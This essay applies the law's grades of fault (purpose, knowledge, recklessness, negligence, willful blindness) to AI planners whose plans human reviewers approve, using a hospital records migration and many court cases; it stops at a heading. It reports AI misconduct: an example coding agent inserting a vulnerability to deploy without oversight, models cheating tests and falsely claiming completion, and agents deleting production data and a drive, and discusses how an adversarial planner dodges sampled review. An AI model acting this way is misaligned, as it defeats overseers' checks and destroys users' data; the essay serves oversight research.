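# Negligent, reckless, knowing or purposeful: applying the law's grades of fault to AI planners

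## Why are AI planners' failures divided into honest and adversarial ones?

An AI planner is an AI system that works out a course of action toward a goal, whether it only proposes the plan or also carries it out. Examples include a coding agent that decides which files to change, and in what order, and a model that drafts a maintenance schedule for an engineer to sign. When a plan does harm, people who work on AI safety usually ask whether the planner made an honest error or was working against the people it served. Criminal law distinguishes more finely between human defendants, separating those who should have seen a danger, those who saw it and went ahead, and those who meant the harm. These distinctions, called grades of fault, may describe an AI planner's failures better than the division into honest and adversarial ones.

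### Planners and reviewers

A reviewer is the person or system that must approve, change or reject a planner's plan. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, based a design on these two roles in an essay on what he calls the open agency model. Generative models propose many different plans, independent critics help to select one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps while others monitor the results. In *Role Architectures*, an essay on the same model, humans make the choice, and AI systems evaluate and explain the options for them. Drexler contrasts this with the older picture of a single agent that both plans and acts, whose plans may be uninterpretable and "in effect secret". A written plan at least gives the reviewer something to read, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

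But a reviewer can read a whole plan without being able to check it. A plan for developing a drug, one of Drexler's examples of suitable work, might contain several thousand decisions, such as which compounds to make, which cells to test them on, what dose to start from and when to abandon a candidate. A reviewer with a month to spare could read all of it, but she could not redo the toxicology behind every dose. Checking each line separately might also miss a fault, because two tests that each look sound may rest on the same wrong assumption about how the liver breaks the compound down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI safety research. Ten papers may each be correct within their stated uncertainty but share an unexamined assumption, in which case they support their joint conclusion far less than ten independent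 papers would.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer is as capable as the planner. Drexler notes that any of the roles could go to an arbitrarily capable model. So the reviewer has to choose which parts of the plan to check, based on where she expects faults.

### The two-way split

Writers on AI safety commonly distinguish two kinds of planner. An honest planner tries to do the task and doesn't choose where its errors fall, so some are in places the reviewer will inspect and others aren't. An adversarial planner pursues a goal the reviewer would reject, and it places the flaw where she will miss it. The two-way split is the practice of treating every planner as one or the other.

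In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that the harm will follow. They write that the risk in misalignment arises because "The AI is an adversary", while the risk in mistakes arises because the real world is complex. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their example of misalignment is a coding system whose developers reward it for every change that goes live. It learns to take shortcuts when the human evaluators are unlikely to notice, and eventually inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight.

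The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, similarly distinguishes AI systems that "aren't actively adversarial" from those that are scheming. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, define a scheming agent as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Both then set scheming aside for a while to ask what can go wrong without it.

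### What the split does for a reviewer

Shah and colleagues separate honest failures from adversarial ones because they group risks by which countermeasures work. Checking randomly chosen steps, for example, can work much better against an honest planner than an adversarial one. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the reviewer has time to examine only 200, chosen at random. If the planner is honest and ten steps scattered through the plan contain errors, she has about an 89 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. The number she finds also gives her a rough idea of how many remain. An adversarial planner needs only one bad step. Her chance of examining that step is 20 per cent, and it falls to zero if the planner can predict which 200 she will choose.

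The kind of checking matters as much as the amount, because mistakes and adversarial behavior call for different safeguards. Shah and colleagues expect testing to work about as well against an AI's mistakes as it does against human error. They would add deployment in stages and "shields", which verify that each action is safe before it takes effect. Testing is much less informative about an adversary, because an adversary can behave well for as long as the evaluation lasts. For adversaries, they borrow the computer security practice of treating the system as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

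Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Most of us rely on the second more than we notice. A researcher who cannot verify every line of a colleague's work often has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, and approves it partly on that basis. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Without it, a reviewer has to judge the plan itself, including parts that could otherwise have gone unchecked.

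Defences built to withstand an adversary can miss honest mistakes. Shah and colleagues argue that such defences should also be enough to prevent harm from mistakes, which is one reason they leave mistakes out of most of their work. This is persuasive for locks and permissions, but a permission system will not find a wrong starting dose in a drug plan if the planner has permission to choose the dose. Also, a reviewer who must treat each of several thousand decisions as possible sabotage loses most of what she gains by delegating the planning.

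### Honest errors that hide

The arithmetic above holds only if a reviewer who examines a faulty step recognises the fault. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that she will. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that human judges notice but not the ones they miss. The errors that survive are therefore mostly the kind reviewers are worst at spotting, even though no planner aimed at that result. If the reviewer in the example recognised only one in ten of the faults she examined, her chance of catching any of the ten honest errors would drop from 89 per cent to about 18. That is slightly worse than her chance of catching the adversary's single flaw, if she could recognise that one on sight.

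Honest errors may also escape review because AI agents make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy of the planner is a poor choice of reviewer.

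This argument is about what training should produce, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure where errors actually fall. They do cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on how often models of spring 2026 misbehaved on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed its task in 29 per cent of samples. These cases do not fit easily into either category, because under the definition that Bowkis and colleagues use, an agent can cheat in isolated cases like these without scheming, yet few people would call such cheating an honest error.

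The definition in Shah and colleagues has the opposite problem. They count a system as "knowing" about a factor behind its harmful output if the factor is present in the system or its training process, even when the model cannot state it and only a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) could detect it. Their definition of misalignment therefore includes a loan-scoring system that is biased against a minority group and an assistant that agrees with whatever its user thinks, though it is hard to see either as an adversary. They do acknowledge that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will mix them.

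*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It divides a model's error on a task into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes, and calls the error incoherent to the extent that it comes from variance. Across all the tasks and frontier models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. For long plans, this favours the view that failures are honest. A planner that goes wrong differently each time shows little sign of a steady hidden aim, and a reviewer can expose many such errors by running it several times and comparing the plans. Bias is harder to interpret, because a blind spot and a hidden goal can both produce the same error on every run.

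The same ambiguity appears outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts that users of AI systems had posted on X and identified 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that suggested scheming or related behaviour. They write that a coding agent that deletes files without being asked may have been pursuing an objective against the user's wishes, or may have misunderstood the instructions. They call the boundary "inherently blurred", and they told their AI classifier to default to ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. That rule is sensible for avoiding overcounting, but it counts every doubtful case as honest. Their middle label, "scheming-related", covers behaviour such as misalignment without concealment or concealment without misalignment, but it does not separate a system that foresaw the damage from one that did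 not.

Bowkis and colleagues weaken the division between honest and adversarial failures, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues blur it, but neither group adds further grades based on what the planner foresaw or wanted.

### A hospital moves its records

Suppose a hospital asks a planner to move its patient records to a new server over a weekend. The plan is to stop new entries on Friday evening, copy the records, switch the staff to the new server, and then wipe the old one. It doesn't include a check that the backup works. The reviewer approves it. The copy is damaged, the backup fails too, and the hospital loses records.

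Three quite different histories could lie behind that plan. Perhaps the planner overlooked the risk, and the possibility of a bad backup played no part in its working. Perhaps it put the chance of a bad backup at one in twenty, worked out that a check would push the move past Monday morning, and gambled. Or perhaps the planner wanted the records gone, and left out the check because a working backup would have saved them. (Words like "gambled" and "wanted" are loose when the subject is a machine, and tightening them takes some work.)

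The three plans can be identical. The damage came from a missing line, which looks the same whatever the reason for its absence. The reviewer can't tell from the plan alone which planner she had. She would need something else, such as a record of how the planner arrived at the plan.

The two-way split easily classifies the planner that overlooked the risk and the planner that wanted the loss, but it has no obvious place for the gambler. Shah and colleagues call a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know that harm would follow. The gambling planner knew only that harm might follow. It was not trying to cause the loss either, and its plan did not depend on the backup failing. The usual remedy for a mistake also does not fit, because Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and the gambling planner already had the information. The hospital would want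 to change how much weight the planner gives to patient records against a deadline.

*Scheming in the wild* describes similar real cases. The coding agent Claude Code ran a single command that deleted a production system holding two and a half years of student submissions. Google's coding tool Antigravity, told to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive without asking for confirmation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that limited capability, such as a failure to model the consequences of an action, may explain the more severe incidents better than scheming does. They may well be right, but failing to model the consequences is a different fault from modelling them and going ahead anyway, and both can occur without scheming.

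### The act and the mental element

Courts often face this difficulty, because a burnt-down house looks much the same whether someone forgot a candle, took a chance with it or set the fire on purpose. For most crimes, the law therefore requires proof of both an act and a mental element. The act (*actus reus*) is outward conduct or, sometimes, a failure to do what the law demanded. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that the offence requires. A minority of offences, called strict liability offences, need no proof of a mental element.

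In all three histories of the hospital case, the plan omits the check, the move goes ahead and the records disappear. Only the mental element differs, and the law grades fault by that element. Roughly, a person acts negligently if they should have seen the risk but didn't, recklessly if they saw it and took it, knowingly if they were practically certain of the harm, and purposely if they aimed at it. The gambling planner, which fit neither category of the two-way split, seems to fit on this scale.

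Whether the law's grades of fault suit machines depends on two questions. Do the grades describe planners better than the split between honest and adversarial failures does, and by enough to change what a reviewer should do with a plan? And can anyone show, from evidence about a machine, which grade a particular failure belongs to?

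## How does the law grade fault between accident and intent?

Lawyers usually take the grades of fault from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. Older statutes described a guilty mind with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The Code's drafters replaced them with four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, Scott England (2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states that have fault provisions of this kind, and writes that these provisions are the Code's greatest influence on American criminal law.

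### Four grades and strict liability

The elements of an offence are the conduct it forbids, the circumstances that make the conduct criminal and, often, a result. In arson, for instance, the elements might be that the defendant lit a fire, that the building belonged to someone else and that the fire damaged it. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines each grade of fault as a state of mind toward a particular element.

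| Grade | Toward a result | Toward a circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is her conscious object to cause it | She is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists |
| Knowledge | She is aware that it is practically certain to follow | She is aware of it |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will follow | She consciously disregards such a risk that it exists |
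| Negligence | She should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will follow, but is not | She should be aware of such a risk that it exists, but is not |

A reckless person is aware of a risk of harm that a negligent person fails to notice. Someone who acts knowingly is practically certain that the harm will happen, but may regret it or not care about it either way. Someone who acts purposely aims to cause it.

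The word "unjustifiable" matters as much as "substantial". Nobody would call a surgeon reckless for operating with even odds of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but a man who plays Russian roulette on a friend for fun is reckless, even though the risk is smaller, at one in six. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Much ordinary carelessness therefore falls short of criminal negligence, even where the victim could sue for damages.

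Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below negligence and requires no proof of any state of mind. Depending on the state, a shopkeeper who sells beer to a seventeen-year-old with a convincing fake identity card may commit such an offence. The Code confines strict liability to violations, which are minor offences that carry no prison term, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a statute that enacts the same four grades, likewise allows a conviction for a violation without proof of any of them.

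Proof of a higher grade of fault also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Negligence means failing to see a risk, so without this rule a man charged with negligently burning down a barn could argue in his defence that he saw the risk, because he lit the fire to destroy the barn. If a statute doesn't specify a mental element, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

### The hospital's records at each grade

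In the hospital example, a plan to move patient records left out a check of the backup, and the hospital lost the records. We will assume for now that a human administrator drew up the plan, because whether the grades can apply to a machine is a separate problem.

In one version she is not at fault. The plan contains no check because the hospital's storage team tested the backup on Thursday and gave her the results, which were good. Over the weekend a hardware defect that even the manufacturer didn't know about corrupts both the new copy and the backup. A careful administrator would have done the same as she did. She would still have to pay under a strict liability statute that fined anyone in charge of a move that lost patient records, even if they had taken care.

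Now suppose no one tested the backup. The administrator has moved a dozen systems without trouble, and it never occurs to her that the backup might be bad. She is negligent if a reasonable administrator would have thought of that risk and her failure to do so was gross. A court might forgive the lapse if the server held canteen menus, but would be less likely to forgive it here because the server held the records of every patient in the hospital.

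The reckless administrator realizes the backup may be bad, puts the chance at one in twenty, and skips the check to save time. But if the old server was failing, and each hour of delay risked losing everything, skipping the check might have been justified. In that case she would not be reckless, even though she saw the same risk and the hospital suffered the same loss.

To act knowingly, she would need to be practically certain of the loss. Suppose that on Sunday she learns that the new copy is damaged and the backup is unreadable. The lease on the old server ends at midnight, and the hospital will owe a penalty if she has not wiped the server by then. She wipes it. She doesn't want the records gone, and she would be glad to hear that a technician had kept another copy.

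The purposeful administrator has approved false bills for years, and the records would prove it. She moves the records in order to lose them. She skips the check because it might lead someone to repair the backup, which would preserve the evidence.

Under the Code, an omission "unaccompanied by action" is a basis for liability only if the law imposes a duty to act. That limit does not apply to the administrator, because she acted when she had the old server wiped. Her failure to check is part of the evidence about how she came to do it.

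### Different grades for different elements

In all these versions, she wipes the server on purpose, but her state of mind toward the loss of the records differs. A court might also have ordered the hospital to preserve one patient's files, with the order unread in the administrator's inbox. If she also knows the backup might fail and goes ahead anyway, she is purposeful about the wipe, reckless about the loss and perhaps negligent about the order. A prosecutor who claims she acted knowingly must therefore specify what she knew.

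A legislature can choose a different grade for each element. If a statute names only one, as in "whoever knowingly destroys a record under a court order", that grade applies to every element under the Code unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. The administrator would not be convicted under this statute because she did not know about the order. When the seriousness of an offence depends on the grade of fault, the Code classifies the offence by the lowest grade that the prosecution establishes for any material element.

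English courts also separate the elements, though less systematically. In a 1991 case (published on BAILII), a woman meant to throw beer over a Miss Beal in a pub, but the glass left her hand and cut Miss Beal. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that defendants are guilty of malicious wounding only if they foresaw that the act might cause some physical harm, but they need not have foreseen harm as serious as what followed. For the lesser offence of assault causing actual bodily harm, the prosecution had to prove a mental element for the assault but not for the injury, so the woman's conviction for that offence stood whether or not she had foreseen any injury.

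### Certainty without desire

Criminal lawyers often test the meaning of intention on a man who insures a cargo and puts a bomb, timed to explode in flight, on the aircraft carrying it. He wants only the insurance money and would be relieved if the crew somehow survived. Under the Model Penal Code he kills knowingly. English murder law has no separate grade of knowledge, so its judges had to decide whether he intends the deaths, and they decided that he can. English lawyers say he has direct intent toward the explosion, which is his aim, and oblique intent toward the deaths, which he foresees as virtually certain.

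The English courts took almost forty years to settle how certain a killer must be of causing death or serious injury to be guilty of murder. Lord Steyn recounts the history in the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). In 1960 the Lords restored the murder conviction of a man who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, after a lower court had reduced it to manslaughter. They held that death or serious injury need only have been "likely", and that the driver was taken to foresee whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the ruling on foresight in 1967. In 1974 three of five judges upheld the conviction of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the children inside. One required a high probability of death or serious injury, another a probability, and the third only that she had realised there was "a serious risk". In 1986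 two striking miners who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver had their murder convictions overturned, because the trial judge's guidance to the jury had not mentioned probability.

Later that year, the Court of Appeal decided *Regina v Ransford Delroy Nedrick* (1986), another case about a fire. Nedrick had poured paraffin through a woman's letterbox and set it alight, he told police, "Just to wake her up and frighten her." Her twelve-year-old son died. The court replaced Nedrick's murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the jury had been told it could convict him of murder if he knew that serious injury was "highly probable." It ruled that when a defendant may not have wanted to hurt anyone, a jury can convict him of murder only if it is sure that death or serious harm was virtually certain and that he realized this. The judgment borrows an illustration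 from an earlier case. A man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester intends to travel there, even if he is only escaping pursuit and Manchester is the last place he wants to be.

In *Woollin*, a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury. Lord Steyn held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. The Lords approved the virtual certainty test and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

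It remained unclear whether a person who foresees a death as certain intends it, or whether the foresight is only strong evidence from which a jury may find intention. *Woollin*, a commentary on the case, says that until Lord Steyn's speech its author had read the earlier law as treating foresight only as evidence of intention, except that a result foreseen as a "moral certainty" counted as intended. The Code avoids this doubt by making practical certainty a separate grade of fault.

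The virtual certainty test also excludes some people whom many would call murderers. Lord Steyn acknowledges the example of a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist may well not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, so he might be guilty only of manslaughter, although a judge could still sentence him to life. The test also excludes the insurance bomber if his detonator works only half the time, because the crew will then probably survive. Yet they will certainly die if the bomb works as he wants. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a definition that would cover him. Under this definition, a person intends a side effect if he knows that it will happen in the ordinary course of events if his plan succeeds.

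### Aiming at something unlikely

A person can also act purposely with little hope of success. An assassin might fire at a politician from so far away that he puts his chance of a hit at one in a hundred. If the bullet kills her, he has killed purposely, because the Code's definition of purpose requires a conscious object but sets no minimum probability. A builder who drops a brick without looking might run the same or a greater risk of killing someone, but he would be at most reckless.

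Purpose therefore depends on what a person is trying to do, not on how certain he is of the result. Likelihood distinguishes knowledge from recklessness, but the Code ranks an assassin with a poor rifle above the insurance bomber, even though the assassin is less certain of the death. Probability still matters as evidence. The *Nedrick* judges observed that a jury may easily conclude that a man who thought the risk slight did not intend the result. That inference is sensible when nobody knows what he was trying to do, but it wouldn't help the assassin, whose aim is plain, or the hospital administrator who wants the records gone but thinks the backup will probably survive.

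It can be harder to tell whether an expected harm is part of the aim or only accompanies it. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but the pain is a side effect, since she would welcome an anaesthetic that removed it. A torturer with the same drill needs the pain, because he expects it to make his victim talk. Even if he takes no pleasure in it and hopes to stop soon, pain is his chosen means, and most lawyers would say that he causes it purposely. The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed testing such cases by asking whether the actor would count the act as a failure if the harm did not occur. The torturer would count a painless drilling as a failure, but the dentist would not.

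In the hospital case, the test distinguishes between two administrators who both know that wiping the server will destroy the records. One is trying to avoid the lease penalty and succeeds whether or not another copy turns up. The other is hiding false bills, which another copy would expose, so she has a reason to look for one and destroy it. The difference matters beyond punishment, because only the second administrator will resist anyone who tries to rescue the records.

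### Seeing the risk

English law went back and forth on whether a reckless person must actually see the danger. In *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), a Court of Criminal Appeal case recounted by the University of Minnesota Law Library, Cunningham tore a gas meter from its pipe in the cellar of an empty house to steal the coins inside, and got eight shillings. He didn't turn off the gas, which seeped through the wall and partly asphyxiated the woman next door as she slept. The prosecution charged him with "maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing, and the trial judge told the jury that the word meant "wicked".

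Stealing from a gas meter is wicked, but it does not show that Cunningham gave any thought to the neighbour. The appeal judges adopted a definition of malice by the law professor C. S. Kenny, part of which appears in *Specific Intention as to Damage Caused*, a digest of the case. Kenny required either an intention to do the particular kind of harm or recklessness about it, meaning that the defendant foresaw such harm might occur and took the risk anyway. He rejected "wickedness in general" as the meaning of malice. The judges quashed the conviction because the jury had never considered what Cunningham foresaw.

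In 1981, in *Caldwell*, a case about a drunken man who set fire to a hotel, the House of Lords widened recklessness about property damage to include creating an obvious risk without giving it any thought. "Obvious" meant obvious to a reasonable adult. Two years later an English court applied this rule to a fourteen-year-old girl with learning difficulties who had burned down a garden shed. The magistrates had found that she would not have recognised the danger even if she had thought about it, but the higher court held that this made no difference.

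The Lords abandoned *Caldwell* in 2003, in another case about children and fire. According to e-lawresources' *R v G & R*, two boys aged eleven and twelve lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions. To be reckless in criminal damage, a defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances he knows of. This brought English recklessness close to the Code's version, and people who give no thought to an obvious danger once again fall short of it.

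### Other ways to draw the scale

The English reversals changed who was guilty of serious crimes, though the defendants' states of mind were the same. Lawmakers choose where one grade stops and another begins. One draft English code added a grade called "heedlessness" between recklessness and negligence, for people who give no thought to an obvious risk. The draft defined negligence more narrowly than heedlessness but ranked heedlessness as more serious. *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, an article from the *Caldwell* years, objects to the added grade because nothing guaranteed that legislators writing new offences would choose rationally between heedlessness and recklessness.

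German law divides the scale differently. Its lowest form of intent is *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent. A person has it if he recognises that his act may cause the harm and accepts that outcome, even if he would rather it did not happen. If he recognises the risk but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen, he has acted with conscious negligence. Both people would be reckless under the Code, but German courts treat the first as an intentional offender and the second as a negligent one because of their different attitudes to the risk.

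In the leading case, from 1955, two men planned to choke an acquaintance unconscious with a leather strap and rob him. Worried that the strap might kill him, they decided to use a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst when they hit him with it, so they went back to the strap, and he died. The men had hoped he would live, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had accepted his death in the legal sense, because they chose to risk it rather than give up the robbery.

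Under this test, the reckless hospital administrator could fall into either of two categories. She has conditional intent if she thinks "and if the records are lost, so be it", but she is consciously negligent if she honestly trusts the backup to hold, even though her estimate is one in twenty in both cases. The difference is very hard to prove, and German judges infer acceptance largely from how dangerous the act was and how clearly the person understood the danger. In 2016, two men raced through central Berlin and one of them killed another driver. The courts took four years to settle that he was guilty of murder, and they reached a different conclusion about the man he was racing.

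### Where the US Supreme Court draws its lines

American judges have a settled list of grades of fault, but they still have to decide which grade is enough for a given purpose. Two recent Supreme Court cases, both with leading opinions by Justice Elena Kagan, set different minimums.

In *Borden v. United States* (2021, text from FindLaw), Borden had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The offence carried at most ten years in prison, but three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" would raise the sentence to at least fifteen. One of his was for reckless aggravated assault. The statute defined a violent felony partly as the use of physical force "against the person of another", and Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, reasoned that this meant force directed at someone. She gave the examples of a driver who steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him,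 and a driver fleeing a crime who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, though he would prefer a clear road. She reasoned that both direct force at a person but a merely reckless driver does not, so Borden's assault conviction did not count as a violent felony. The American Law Institute's site, The ALI Adviser, summarises her reasoning as being that recklessness and negligence both show insufficient concern with a risk, while purpose and knowledge involve a deliberate choice to do harm. Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the fifth vote for a different reason, and the four dissenters would have counted reckless assault as violent.

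Recklessness was not enough in *Borden*, but it was in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, some of which envisaged her death. Colorado's courts had convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, whether or not he understood that. The majority held that this was a negligence standard and might frighten people out of lawful speech. But the state did not have to prove that he wanted to threaten her or knew that he was doing so. It had to prove only that he was aware that others could regard his messages as threatening violence, and sent them anyway.

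Kagan wrote that judges don't often distinguish purpose from knowledge, and that "a greater gap separates those two from recklessness." Both of her opinions place recklessness somewhere in the middle of the scale, but it was not enough for the fifteen-year minimum sentence in *Borden* and was enough for a threat conviction in *Counterman*. The cases are consistent because the two fault requirements served different aims. Congress meant the minimum sentence for people likely to turn a gun on someone deliberately. In *Counterman*, the Court had to protect speakers without making dangerous people too hard to convict, and Kagan observed that each step up the scale makes the state's proof harder. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough for Counterman, whose messages were part of a stalking case, but she would not have extended that standard to all threats. Justice Amy Coney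 Barrett would have kept the reasonable-person test.

### Should negligence count at all?

*Counterman* excludes negligence from one area of law. Some scholars would remove it from criminal law altogether. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people deserve punishment only for risks they consciously choose to impose. A negligent person made no such choice, and nothing she was aware of when she acted gave her a reason to act differently. The threat of punishment cannot deter her either, because she doesn't believe it applies to her situation. Alexander and Ferzan would also merge purpose and knowledge into recklessness, leaving one kind of fault that varies in seriousness. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the case of the two boys, took a more moderate position. He thought that a person who does not see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative,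 but should not be convicted of a serious crime for either failing.

The classic reply came from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart denied that "I didn't think" is the same excuse as "I couldn't help it". Most people can pay attention when they have reason to, and someone who had the ability and a fair opportunity to take care can reasonably be blamed for failing to. He also thought that the threat of punishment could make people think before they act. Supporters of *Caldwell* added that if only conscious risk-taking counts as recklessness, a man who cares so little about others that he never considers their safety is treated more leniently than one who worries about it and goes ahead anyway.

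Hart's reply is strong for a competent adult who was not paying attention, but weak for the girl in the garden shed. He saw this, and argued that punishing negligence is fair only if the law considers what the particular person was capable of. The Code leaves some room for that, because it compares the defendant with a reasonable person "in the actor's situation" without specifying how much about the actor counts as part of the situation. A court could take account of blindness or a sudden heart attack and still refuse to lower the standard for a bad temper or a poor memory.

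As a compromise, the drafters allowed negligence to support a conviction only where a statute provides for it and the lapse is gross, usually with lower penalties. Under the Code, killing someone negligently is a less serious felony than killing recklessly. That seems a fair balance for deciding whom to punish, but a hospital that has just lost its records also needs to prevent another loss, so it has to distinguish negligence from recklessness whether or not either deserves a criminal penalty. An administrator who never thinks about backups may need only a checklist, but one who thought about them and took the risk anyway would learn nothing new from it.

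## When does avoiding knowledge count as knowledge?

Suppose the hospital administrator notices that the backup log has no entries for the past six weeks. Perhaps only the logging stopped, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the backup itself is six weeks old. She could find out in ten minutes by searching the backup for a recent patient's file. Hospital rules require anyone who finds a bad backup to report it and postpone the move. So she doesn't look, and if the records are lost, she can truthfully say she didn't know.

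The administrator is at least reckless, because she saw the risk and went ahead without checking. But she also would rather not know the answer, whereas someone who skipped the check only to save time would be glad if a colleague told her. Lawyers call the administrator's state of mind willful blindness, or willful ignorance, and courts often treat it as knowledge.

### The secret compartment

The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell drove into the country with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. He testified that he didn't know the marijuana was there. Some of the evidence suggested that he was lying. Other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment and had reason to suspect what was in it, but took care not to find out.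 The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he didn't know about the marijuana, provided his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. It also feared that drug traffickers would exploit a narrower rule, because many couriers can truthfully say they have no positive knowledge of what they carry.

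Four judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected that the jury could have convicted Jewell without finding that he thought drugs were likely. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may choose not to look inside before taking it home, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

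Kennedy preferred the rule in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." The exception protects anyone who honestly holds that belief, however foolish it is. The rule applies only to existing facts, and knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty. The administrator could therefore count as knowing that the backup is out of date but as only reckless about the loss of the records, because the new copy may turn out fine.

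### A copied deep fryer

The modern test comes from a patent dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, copied all but the cosmetic features of a French company's deep fryer for the American market. The fryer it copied was sold in Hong Kong and had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its fryer might infringe, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find the French company's patent and cleared the fryer for sale.

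The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices thought this too weak, because a known risk may be small and an indifferent person may do nothing to stay ignorant. They still upheld the judgment against Pentalpha. They could think of no motive for withholding the information from the lawyer except to make a later denial plausible.

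A reckless person, by contrast, need not think the harm likely or avoid information about it, and a negligent person does not suspect it at all. An administrator who thought there was a one in twenty chance that a backup was bad would not be willfully blind under this test, even if she dreaded finding out.

It is less clear whether merely failing to look is a "deliberate action". Pentalpha's conduct included keeping quiet, so an omission can apparently be part of one. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction based on *Jewell*, jurors decide whether the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth", and carelessness or foolishness is not enough. Since a 2007 decision, prosecutors in that circuit have not had to prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence. A judge may still tell jurors that someone who failed to investigate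 out of concern for her safety did not act deliberately.

In their 1994 article *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, the philosophers Husak and Callender would require less suspicion but a particular motive. In their example, a foreigner offers a tourist $100 to carry a suitcase home and won't say what is in it. A tourist who accepts is a clear case of willful ignorance. Now suppose three tourists each take a suitcase after the foreigner assures them that two of the three are empty. Each can think his own is probably harmless, but Husak and Callender consider all three willfully ignorant, because each has good reason to be suspicious and chooses not to look.

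| | Suspicion required | Avoidance required | Motive required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code* | Awareness of a high probability, without a belief to the contrary | None stated | None stated |
| U.S. Supreme Court | Belief in a high probability | Deliberate actions | None stated |
| Ninth Circuit | Awareness of a high probability, without a belief to the contrary | Deliberate avoidance | No need to prove a wish for a defence |
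| Husak and Callender | Well-founded suspicion, even below 50 per cent | Failure to use quick, reliable and ordinary means | A wish to keep a defence against blame |

The hospital administrator probably meets all four definitions. She would fail the last one if she skipped the check out of laziness.

### Is it as bad as knowing?

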